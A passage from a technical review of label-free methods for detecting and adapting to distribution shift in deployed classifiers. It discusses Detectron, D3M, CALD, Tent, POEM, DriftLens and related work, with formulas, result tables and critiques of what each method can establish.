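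Ginsberg and colleagues proved a result about a rival that disagrees with f on n unseen new inputs more often than on n unseen old ones. If the probability of this exceeds

½ × [1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n, the input distribution must have changed. For n = 10, the threshold is about 41%. The theorem establishes a shift but not that the shift is harmful. It also requires fresh inputs for measuring disagreement, while Detectron measures it on the inputs that the rivals trained on, because splitting a sample of ten or twenty would leave too few.

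### D3M

Detectron needs the original training data after deployment and trains new models for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which avoids both. D3M's deployed model has a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a normal distribution over the labels' scores instead of fixed scores. The model predicts from the average, and random draws from the distribution provide the rival predictions.

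Before deployment, the operator takes m held-out old inputs and draws 5,000 sets of rival labels for them. D3M computes how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions and keeps the highest rate,

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[rival label k for xᵢ ≠ prediction for xᵢ].

The operator repeats this 1,000 times to learn how φ varies without a shift. After deployment, D3M computes φ for m new inputs and raises an alarm if φ falls in the top α fraction of the recorded values. This requires no further training and no access to the training data.

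Because only the last layer is random, the rivals' scores are mostly highest for the same label as the average. D3M therefore rescales the scores by a "temperature", converts them to probabilities, and draws each rival label at random from those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for all but one dataset, the chance that a random label differs from the prediction is one minus the model's confidence. φ then depends only on how confident the deployed model is about the batch. In practice, D3M is close to a monitor of average uncertainty, and it can raise an alarm when inputs move towards a decision boundary that is still correct.

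The table gives the share of tests in which each of three detectors found a shift known to reduce accuracy, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. In the heart disease data, the shift is to patients from other hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from a new hospital. BBSD compares the distributions of a classifier's outputs.

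| Detector | Heart, 10 inputs | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Both disagreement tests did much better than BBSD on small samples. D3M performed about as well as Detectron, but its results varied more between runs. On the heart data with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33. With 200 inputs, it detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets. These results somewhat overstate D3M's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for their detection rate on the shifted data and counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10%. An operator can check the false alarm rate in advance but can't tune the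 detector on a future shift.

D3M was also tested on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, where the model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy in later half-years. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 became clearly less accurate when patients over 85 were mixed in. Every detector detected this harmful shift, so D3M's advantage in this data was that it raised fewer false alarms than the others when accuracy had held up.

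### When disagreement implies harm

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift "deteriorating" if some other classifier in the model class has a low error rate on old data and disagrees with the deployed model more often on new inputs than on old ones. If the true labelling rule is in the model class and hasn't changed, every shift that raises the deployed model's error rate meets this definition, because the true rule is itself an accurate classifier in that class.

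A disagreement test can miss a harmful shift when the true rule lies outside the class, as happens with the crop classifier if all the rivals must also use a single cut-off. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 would raise the error rate in the dry district from 11.8% to about 39%, yet it would contradict the deployed rule on only 14% of wet fields. No accurate rival can disagree much with the deployed rule in the wet district, so the test would not detect the shift even though the error rate rose to 50%.

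Disagreement can also occur without harm. If the inputs in case (a) of the worked example had moved to N(6,1), the deployed rule, x > 0, would still have been right almost every time. But the old data can't rule out a classifier that predicts 1 only between 0 and 4, because it is practically as accurate on that data. This classifier would wrongly disagree with the deployed rule on 98% of the new inputs.

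The D3M paper gives a condition under which extra disagreement would prove that accuracy has fallen. The disagreement rate must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs (the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs). No classifier that makes errors can meet this condition, because the inputs on which two models disagree form a set, and the probability of a set can't rise by more than κ.

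The paper's guarantees apply to an ideal version of D3M that searches every accurate rival. If none of them disagrees more on the new inputs, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If some rival does, let ξ be the largest such increase. The number of new inputs needed to detect the shift with probability of about 1 − β is then of the order of

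[d + ln(1/β)] / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where d is the VC dimension of the set of accurate rivals. This requires ξ to exceed 2ε, so for a classifier with a 10% error rate, disagreement must rise by more than 20 percentage points before the guarantee applies.

The ideal test compares the highest disagreement rate on new inputs with the highest rate on old inputs. The two maximums may come from different rivals. If the old maximum is at least as high as the new one, the test detects a deteriorating shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, no matter how much data it receives. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a more accurate base model to reduce this risk. They also note that with very complex model classes, most shifts count as deteriorating.

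### CALD: using the loss on old examples

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a large pretrained model for tabular data. It takes labelled examples and new inputs together and predicts the missing labels without training on the task. Detectron's method of training rivals doesn't carry over easily because there is no task-specific training to repeat. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD) for two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL.

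The operator first sets aside some labelled old examples as an anchor set, separate from those that the network uses to make predictions. When a batch of unlabelled inputs arrives, CALD records the network's predictions for it. It then adjusts the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 gradient steps to reduce

L = L_anchor + L_disagree.

L_anchor is the average of −log q(y|x) over the anchor set, where q(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to the true label. It is low when the decoder classifies the anchor examples correctly and confidently. L_disagree is Detectron's disagreement loss averaged over the batch, and it is low when the decoder's predictions on the batch differ from its original ones. The rest of the network stays fixed, and CALD restores the original decoder before testing another batch.

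The test statistic is the anchor loss after the 50 steps. Before deployment, the operator runs the same procedure on 50 batches of old inputs and records their anchor losses. CALD raises an alarm if a new batch's anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the recorded losses.

A low loss on old examples may seem an odd warning sign, but it means that the decoder could contradict itself on the new batch without losing accuracy on the anchors. To a first approximation, each gradient step changes the anchor loss by

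−η × (‖g_a‖² + g_a·g_e),

where g_a and g_e are the gradients of L_anchor and L_disagree, and η is the step size. The product g_a·g_e is an average over pairs of one anchor example and one new input. Each pair contributes the inner product of their representations, multiplied by a number that depends on their labels.

If the new input and the anchor example have similar representations and the same label, the anchor loss pushes the decoder towards that label while the disagreement loss pushes it away. The product is then negative, so the anchor loss falls slowly or rises. If the representations are nearly at right angles, the decoder can change its predictions for the new input with little effect on its predictions for the anchor example, so the disagreement loss barely slows the fall in the anchor loss.

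Nguyen and colleagues proved that the expected anchor loss is lower for batches sufficiently far from the old data. The proof's condition didn't hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it, so they measured the gradients directly. As the theory predicts, g_a·g_e was higher on shifted batches for nine of the ten. CALD's false alarm guarantee is firmer. With K calibration batches and settings fixed in advance, it raises an alarm on an unshifted batch with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% here.

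### Rotating the boundary and moving along it

In a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian data, Nguyen and colleagues compared a harmful change, which rotated the boundary between the classes, with a benign one, which moved the inputs along the boundary and left the predictions as accurate as before. They made the two changes the same size in feature space, so a detector that measured only distance could not have told them apart.

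CALD's AUROC is the probability that it scores a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. As the rotation increased and accuracy fell, the AUROC rose steadily from 0.5 to 1. A harmless move of 0.7 standard deviations along the boundary left it near 0.5, but CALD raised alarms after moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations, which were just as harmless.

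CALD receives no labels for the new batch, so the rotation it detected must also have moved the inputs. It could not have detected a rotation that left the inputs in place, like the 30-degree rotation that margin monitoring missed. The simulation shows that CALD can respond when a harmful change also moves the inputs, but not that it can detect a new labelling rule.

### Fourteen real shifts

Nguyen and colleagues then compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 inputs. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the threshold for telling a real drop from sampling noise with 1,280 examples. Seven shifts were harmful and seven were benign.

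The table shows how often some of the detectors raised an alarm, on average, in each group, with separate results for three benign datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measure how far the new representations are from the old ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how much worse an input fits its nearest class than it fits the data as a whole. Plain confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its prediction.

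| Detector | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts | Adult | Bank | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% | 31% | 95% | 41% |
| Plain confidence | 95% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 0% | 98% | 92% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

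Nearest-neighbour distance raised alarms equally often on harmful and benign shifts, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. MMD was only slightly better. Relative Mahalanobis distance raised fewer false alarms but missed a third of the harmful batches. CALD with TabICL had the best balance in the table between detecting harm and avoiding false alarms. It caught nearly all the harmful shifts and raised no alarm on Adult, where the data changed from men's incomes to women's and accuracy rose by about nine points.

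However, its advantage over plain confidence was modest. CALD with TabPFN did worse than plain confidence overall because it missed many more harmful shifts and raised almost as many false alarms. It detected only 19% of the shifted batches on Camelyon17, compared with 100% for CALD with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, isn't flexible enough to respond to subtle changes within groups. In their summary, they often report the better of the two networks for each dataset, but an operator has to choose one before the shift occurs. They also used known shifted data to choose the learning rates, so the false alarm guarantee doesn't cover these results. A fixed learning rate gave similar average detection performance.

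The Bank data consists of calls by a Portuguese bank's telemarketers before and after the financial crash of September 2008. CALD's alarms there count as false because accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, which is below the threshold for harm but could still be a real loss that some operators would want to know about. CALD failed more clearly on the Diabetes data, which moved from emergency hospital admissions to planned ones. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but CALD still raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches.

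### Why harmless shifts set off alarms

If P(Y|X) stays fixed, only the first part of the earlier decomposition of the change in loss remains. Let e(x) be the probability that the deployed classifier makes a mistake at input x. When the density of inputs changes from p₀ to p₁, the error rate changes by

∫ e(x) [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] dx.

Nguyen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from the ratio of the two densities. Inputs that the classifier always gets right have e(x) = 0 and contribute nothing, however much their distribution changes.

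Suppose a classifier gets every input in one region wrong and every other input right, and 10% of the old inputs fall in that region. If the region's share doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the error rate rises by ten percentage points and the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 0.1. If the share stays at 10%, the other 90% can be redistributed outside the region in any way without changing the error rate, but the total variation distance can approach 0.9. A general measure of distance such as total variation can therefore be much larger for a harmless shift than for a harmful one.

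CALD's anchor loss depends on every input in the batch, including those the classifier gets right. With TabPFN, the average anchor loss on Diabetes was 0.35 lower for shifted batches than for unshifted ones. On Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, it was only 0.07 lower. The Diabetes shift was harmless but produced the stronger signal because it changed the representations in a way that made disagreement easier.

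Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor based on representations can match its alarms perfectly to harm. This is true of monitors that don't know where the mistakes are. But if P(Y|X) is fixed, an operator can estimate e(x) from old labelled examples wherever old inputs occurred. The importance weights w(x) then give the change in the error rate without new labels, as

E_old[(w(X) − 1) × loss(f(X), Y)].

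Like any use of importance weights, this can't cover regions with no old inputs. A disagreement test can still help there by showing that the old data doesn't determine the predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a second signal, the fall in the network's average confidence between the anchor set and the new batch. An alarm would then require both a low anchor loss and a large fall in confidence. The extra condition can only remove alarms. It tracks harm only if confidence still matches accuracy on the new inputs, which can't be checked without labels.

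An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to collect labels from the new inputs, but not to adopt the rival's predictions, because the rival was trained to contradict the deployed model whether or not that model was right. Nguyen and colleagues also advise running a detector before using any model that adapts to drift, partly because one such model, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, didn't close the accuracy gap in their tests.

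### Concept change and rigid learners

According to its documentation, CALD does not cover concept shift, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as undetectable without labels from the new data. Detectron and D3M also assume that P(Y|X) is fixed. As with other detectors that use no new labels, the absence of an alarm from a disagreement test is therefore not evidence that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

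Disagreement also fails as a signal if the learner can't easily change its predictions. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço et al., May 2026) tested disagreement-based detection on ensembles of incremental decision trees, such as Hoeffding trees, which are among the best learners for streams of tabular data. The detector split each batch into two consecutive windows and trained a separate copy of the ensemble on each, using the opposite of the ensemble's own predictions as labels. It raised an alarm if a statistical test found that disagreement among members differed significantly between the two copies.

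The method worked reasonably well with ensembles of 100 small neural networks. With ensembles of 100 incremental trees, its alarms usually came later and were often false. On one stream with abrupt drifts and ten features, the neural networks took 490 examples on average to detect a drift and raised no false alarms, while the trees took 2,000 and raised 18. HDDM, an error-rate detector, took 61 examples and raised two false alarms on the same stream, but it needs labels.

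Even the neural networks' results don't show that disagreement can detect concept change from inputs alone. Some of the streams, such as SEA, change the labelling rule without changing the inputs. The ensembles' training intensity depended on their current error, so information from the labels probably reached the detector through training.

Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the trees' failure to their rigidity. A neural network can adjust all its weights after a few examples, but an incremental tree learns mainly by adding splits and rarely revises old ones. Training on reversed labels therefore changes its predictions slowly, and the resulting disagreement reflects the tree's earlier training more than the new data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary rigidity separately from the other differences between trees and neural networks. The result also doesn't rule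 out disagreement tests for all trees, since Ginsberg and colleagues used Detectron successfully with gradient-boosted trees, which they trained from scratch on whole datasets.

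## Changing predictions from representation movement alone

The label-free detectors described so far raise alarms but don't change the classifier. Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model's predictions using only new, unlabelled inputs. Its supporters point to large gains on noisy or blurred images, where labels would arrive too late to help. The objection is that unlabelled inputs can't show whether the correct labels have changed, so every gain depends on an assumption that the inputs can't confirm.

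### Tent, step by step

Much of the later work builds on a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. The operator has a trained neural network and a stream of unlabelled inputs, but no training data. Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, where it adjusts less than 1% of the parameters. For each internal feature x, a normalisation layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γx̄ + β.

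Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, which normally come from the training data, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Tent processes each batch of inputs as follows.

1. It discards the old μ and σ and computes new ones from the batch, one layer at a time.
2. The network predicts a label for every input in the batch.
3. Tent computes the average entropy of these predictions. The entropy of one prediction is −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability given to label c. It is 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.67 for 0.6 and 0.4.
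4. It moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The new values take effect from the next batch.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because a network's confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right, and entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. They tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, the unadapted network's error rate was 40.8%. New normalisation statistics alone (step 1) reduced it to 17.3%, and the full method to 14.3%.

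Tent also adapted a network from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, cutting the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the data. When the network was instead trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, its error rate was 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent. Methods that also used the original training data did much better on this harder shift, with error rates as low as 38.7%.

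### What each method assumes

If P(Y|X) is fixed, as importance weighting assumes, an update is justified only where the learned boundary was already wrong for the inputs that now arrive. This assumption does not justify either part of Tent.

Updating the normalisation statistics is justified if a corruption has shifted or rescaled the features without changing the labels of the underlying objects. Suppose the inputs to the classifier from the worked example, which predicts 1 when x > 0, move from N(0,1) to N(1.5,1). Subtracting the new mean is equivalent to moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.5, which changes the prediction for 43% of inputs. Whether this helps depends on why the inputs rose. The table gives the resulting error rates.

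| Reason for the higher readings | Cut-off stays at 0 | Cut-off moves to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The population changed, as in case (a) | 11% | 39% |
| The sensor reads 1.5 too high | 44% | 22% |

The unlabelled readings have the same distribution in both rows, so the operator cannot use them to determine which row applies, but might be able to use a maintenance record for the sensor.

The faulty sensor also complicates the claim that correcting for real drift requires labels. Every object keeps its label, but a reading of 1 now comes from an object whose true value is −0.5, so P(Y|X) has changed at every reading. This is real drift by definition, yet normalisation corrects it without labels because the operator knows what kind of fault occurred. The distinction between virtual and real drift matters less for photographs, because heavily blurred images hardly ever occurred in the old data and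 so had no well-established P(Y|X) that could change.

Normalisation also works only if the mix of labels stays roughly the same. Suppose two equally common classes follow N(−1,1) and N(1,1), and the upper class then grows to 90% of the data. The best cut-off falls from 0 to −1.1, but the mean of the inputs rises to 0.8, which moves the normalised cut-off to 0.8 as well. The error rate is 16% with the old cut-off, 7% with the best one and 38% after normalisation. A single batch that contains mostly one class has the same effect, because the prediction for an input depends on the other inputs in its batch.

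Entropy minimisation relies on the classes forming separate clusters. A classifier is least confident near its boundary, so lowering the average entropy pushes the boundary away from places where inputs are common. If a sparse gap separates the classes, the boundary tends to settle there. If the classes overlap so much that their inputs form a single cluster, the sparse regions are at its edges, and the boundary moves towards one of them until nearly every input receives the same label.

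### Gains and collapses

Tent has produced both large gains and complete failures in recent tests on CIFAR-10-C. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran it on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity with a conventional image classifier. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. On the hardest combination, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27% to 67%.

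New normalisation statistics accounted for most of this gain, raising average accuracy by 12.2 points without entropy minimisation. Tent reduced accuracy in six of the 75 combinations. All six were mild changes in appearance, such as slightly brighter images, and the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate on them. The losses were small, for example 1.1 points for the mildest change in brightness. Tent showed no sign of collapse over a continuous stream of 256 batches.

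The results were much worse for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing its representation with those of written class names. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) tested seven of them. With one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, Tent raised accuracy on weather corruptions from 76% to 85% but lowered it on noise from 45% to 24%. The average over all corruptions rose by less than a point, which hid both changes. With another version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 35% to 12%, barely above the 10% a model would get by giving every image the same label.

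Kang and Guo trace these collapses to the representations. Noise makes the representations of different images more alike, so they all end up close to one direction in feature space. If they are close enough, the same class has the highest score for every image. Entropy minimisation then strengthens this bias. The entropy of a prediction is never less than −log of its highest probability, so if every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least

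exp(−L),

where L is the average entropy. When Tent has reduced L to 0.1, the favoured class therefore has an average probability of at least 90%. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models. On the corruptions where this happened, it gave 61% to 96% of images the same label on average, depending on the model.

Work on other kinds of model points to the same weakness. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), on medical images, reports that a shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation starts, so that entropy minimisation reinforces the wrong grouping. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving the model. A network can enlarge all its scores, which makes it more confident without changing any label, or it can push every input towards a dominant class. Collapse was more likely with weaker base models, whose initial predictions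 are less reliable.

Researchers have added safeguards to entropy minimisation. SAR, which *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes and extends, learns only from inputs with low entropy and restores the original model when average entropy falls too low. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested EATA, another method that filters out unreliable inputs. In their version, the filter left so little to learn from that results differed from plain normalisation by only 0.09 points on average.

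CAMA, Kang and Guo's own method, controls how often the model predicts each class. It minimises

average entropy + λ × KL(p̄ ‖ π),

where p̄ is the average prediction for the batch, π is an estimate of how common each class is, and KL measures how far p̄ is from π. CAMA estimates π before adapting, from the order in which the model ranks the classes for the first few batches. It was the most accurate method in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On the version of CLIP where Tent gained less than a point, CAMA raised average accuracy from 61% to 79%.

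These are strong results against collapse, but CIFAR-10-C is a favourable test for the estimate of π because its ten classes are equally common and CAMA's calculation pulls the estimated class shares closer together. CAMA also constrains only the share of each class. If two equally common classes exchanged labels, the correct π would not change, and the objective would not favour the new labels over the old ones.

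### Adapting in proportion to the evidence of a shift

The losses on mild corruptions suggest that a model should stay unchanged until there is evidence of a shift. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) applies this idea in a method called POEM, which adapts the model to restore the entropies it had on its original data instead of minimizing them.

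Before deployment, POEM records the distribution of the model's entropies on unlabelled held-out inputs. It then converts the entropy of each new prediction into its percentile in that distribution, u. Without a shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. POEM tests this by placing imaginary bets, starting with a wealth of 1 and multiplying it after each input by

1 + ε(u − 0.5).

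POEM sets the stake ε, which lies between −2 and 2, before observing u. If ε is 1 and u is 0.9, the wealth grows by 40%. Without a shift, u averages 0.5 and no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If entropies have risen, POEM learns to bet on high percentiles, and its wealth grows.

The stake also determines the update. POEM gives each prediction a target percentile,

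Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u,

and adjusts the normalisation layers to bring the prediction's entropy closer to the entropy at that percentile. With ε at 1, a prediction at the 90th percentile has a target at about the 86th. With ε at 0, the target equals the current value and the model doesn't change. POEM therefore has no fixed alarm threshold. Its updates grow with the evidence of a shift and fade once the entropies look normal again.

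Bar and colleagues illustrate how POEM differs from Tent with two equally common classes that follow N(−1,1) and N(1,1). The classes overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single peak. Even without a shift, entropy minimisation moves the boundary until the classifier gives every input the same label, while POEM barely moves the boundary. When every input moves up by 1 and keeps its label, POEM restores the original accuracy, but entropy minimisation again leads the classifier to give every input the same label.

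They also tested POEM on severely corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, with the model adapting after every image. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

On uncorrupted photographs, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but the others changed the model's parameters more than POEM did and tended to make the model's confidence less reliable. Bar and colleagues call POEM's restraint a "no-harm" effect. It applies when nothing has shifted, not whenever a shift is harmless. In case (a), the inputs move away from the boundary and the entropies fall, although the old rule is still best. Matching the old entropies exactly would move the cut-off to 1.5 and raise the error rate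 from 11% to 39%, as normalisation does.

Bar and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that each new input is a transformed version of an input from the original distribution, and that the transformation leaves its label probabilities unchanged. The betting test can detect a change in entropies but not whether such a transformation caused it. They acknowledge that label shift could also trigger needless adaptation.

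### Two worlds with the same inputs

An example with two possible worlds makes the objection to all these methods exact. The worlds share their old labelled data and their new unlabelled inputs. A region R contains a proportion r of the new inputs. In one world, every input in R keeps its old label, and in the other, every label in R flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

A rule that receives no new labels gets exactly the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction in R is right in one world and wrong in the other. If e₁ and e₂ are the proportions of all inputs that fall in R and receive a wrong prediction in each world, then

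e₁ + e₂ = r,

and the larger of the two is at least r/2. More unlabelled data doesn't help, and neither does a better representation, because the representations are also identical. A rule that chooses at random has the same limit on average.

The 30-degree rotation that margin monitoring missed is an example. The old and rotated boundaries disagree on a sixth of inputs. Keeping the old boundary gives no errors if the labels stayed the same and errors on that sixth if they changed with the rotation. Rotating the boundary gives the reverse. Any label-free rule gets each of those inputs wrong in one case or the other, so in at least one case it gets at least a twelfth of all inputs wrong.

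When labels are noisy, the same argument applies to the best predictions instead of the labels. In the sensor example, the best prediction for readings between 0 and 1.5 is 1 if the population changed and 0 if the sensor is at fault. These readings make up 43% of the total, so a label-free rule must differ from the best prediction on at least 22% of inputs in one of the two situations.

A few labels would usually be enough to identify the cause. About 82% of the objects with readings between 0 and 1.5 have label 1 if the population changed, compared with 25% if the sensor is at fault. An operator who labelled ten of these objects, and concluded that the population had changed if more than half had label 1, would be right about 98% of the time.

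The argument limits the worst case but does not imply that the two worlds are equally likely. An operator with good reason to think labels rarely flip should keep the old predictions in R, and one who knows the sensor is faulty should change them. The argument also does not favour the old model, because keeping it is itself a label-free rule that fails completely in R if the labels have flipped.

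### A theorem on uncertainty scores

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument for detection. The paper concerns a model that ranks about a hundred shares by expected return. A second model, g, estimates how wrong each of the first model's predictions is likely to be. An investor would benefit if these estimates could be combined into a warning that the ranking had stopped working.

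Suppose that a detector sees only the scores g(x₁), …, g(x_N) for N shares and has to decide which of two market regimes produced them. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the N inputs, taken together, in the two regimes. Sanderink proved that the detector's balanced accuracy, its average rate of correct answers over the two regimes, is at most

½(1 + δ).

The proof combines two standard facts. The best test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of one half plus half their total variation distance, and applying a fixed function such as g to the data can't increase that distance. If the relation between inputs and returns changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, δ is zero and every detector of this kind performs at chance, however many shares there are. The same bound covers detectors that use scores from many days, if δ is computed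 over whole sequences of inputs.

Sanderink notes that the impossibility was already known from research on drift. She adds results for when the inputs do move. If g's average estimate matches the true average error in each regime, apart from a constant, and the inputs are nearly independent, the average score becomes an accurate measure of the model's error as N grows. An operator can't check the first condition without labels from the new regime.

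Share prices also violate the second condition, because they tend to move together. If the scores have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

With ρ at 0.2, the average of 100 shares is about as precise as the average of five independent ones, and the average of 10,000 shares would be hardly more precise.

Her experiments follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images per condition, average scores identified harmful corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When she changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. This was guaranteed because the detector received the same images both times, so the result illustrates the theorem but adds no evidence for it. On the shares, average scores separated good trading days from bad ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based mainly on how well recent rankings had matched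 actual returns, which are the labels here, reached 0.72.

### When real changes also move the inputs

Supporters of adaptation, like those of margin monitoring, can reply that real concept changes seldom leave P(X) unchanged. A recession, for example, alters both who applies for a loan and who repays it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X) "mixture drift" and points out that it can be detected without labels, unlike a change in P(Y|X) alone. The paper doesn't measure how common mixture drift is, so the reply is plausible but unproven.

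Even if mixture drift is the usual case, this answers only half of the objection. Input movement can show that something has changed, but it may not show which of the two worlds the classifier is now in, because the new inputs can lie far from the old ones and still be identical in both worlds, as in the sensor example. Tan and colleagues' detector tests only whether the distribution of inputs has changed, so its alarm doesn't distinguish mixture drift from virtual drift or show which labels to change.

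To correct predictions without labels, an operator needs outside knowledge that links a type of movement to a type of label change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN builds in this knowledge before deployment by training a prior-fitted network on synthetic datasets in which the relations between variables change over time, so that it would learn how drift usually continues. This helps only if real drift resembles the synthetic drift.

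Nguyen and colleagues, who developed CALD, tested the drift-resilient network on their 14 datasets. Accuracy on shifted data was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with this network, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful. Results were measurably worse on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. These three datasets consist of images that another network had converted into tables of features, and shifts in those features may be very different from the changes in the synthetic data.

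### What a DriftLens alarm establishes

DriftLens, from Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, measures representation movement directly. It takes the representations that a deep network computes for a window of new inputs, reduces their number of dimensions, and summarises them by their mean μ_w and covariance matrix Σ_w. It then computes the Fréchet distance from the same summary of the training data, μ_b and Σ_b:

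‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_bΣ_w)).

The first term measures how far the centre has moved, and the second measures how much the spread has changed. DriftLens computes this distance once for the whole window and once for each predicted label. To set the thresholds, it draws 10,000 random windows from data without drift, computes their distances, discards the largest 1% and uses the largest remaining distance.

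Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens detected drift better than earlier methods in 15 of 17 tests on text, images and audio, and ran at least five times faster. Its distances also tracked the actual amount of drift, with a correlation of at least 0.85. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the representations have moved further than sampling variation would explain. The per-class distances also show which predicted classes moved most. However, with a hundred classes and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about one class would exceed its threshold in a typical window without drift.

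An alarm does not show that accuracy has fallen or that any label has changed. With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It is 2.25 in case (a) of the worked example, where no prediction should change, and zero in case (c) with the original inputs, where 19% of predictions should change. Greco and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They state that without labels only a change in P(X) can be considered, and they leave adaptation out of scope.

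### Relabelling stored examples or replacing them

In continual learning, many systems keep a small memory of old labelled examples and train on them alongside new data to prevent forgetting. Real drift can make the stored labels wrong. In 2021, Korycki and Krawczyk proposed using class centroids, the average representation of each class, to decide whether to relabel stored examples.

This works well for some changes, such as when the reader of property news buys her flat and what she finds relevant reverses. The stored articles are still typical of what the site publishes, so swapping their labels updates the memory. But the centroids reflect the change only if they are computed using recent true labels. Centroids of predicted classes would be the same whether or not her interests had changed, because the articles and the model's predictions would be the same.

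In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) object that the method treats drift only as a change of labels, and only between two labels, like and dislike. In many applications, the labels stay the same while the appearance of a class changes. They give the example of a model that learns to tell kittens from adult dogs and later has to tell adult cats from puppies. The stored examples of kittens are still cats, so relabeling them would be a mistake, but those examples contain little information about what adult cats look like.

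Their alternative, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), replaces the stored examples. For each class that reappears, it compares the entropies of a pretrained network's predictions on the stored examples and on new examples with the same label. If a statistical test finds a difference, AMR replaces all the stored examples of that class with new labelled ones. Ordinary random replacement would be much slower. In a memory of 500 examples, 125 new examples of one class would displace only about 11 of its 50 old ones, according to Ashrafee and colleagues' formula.

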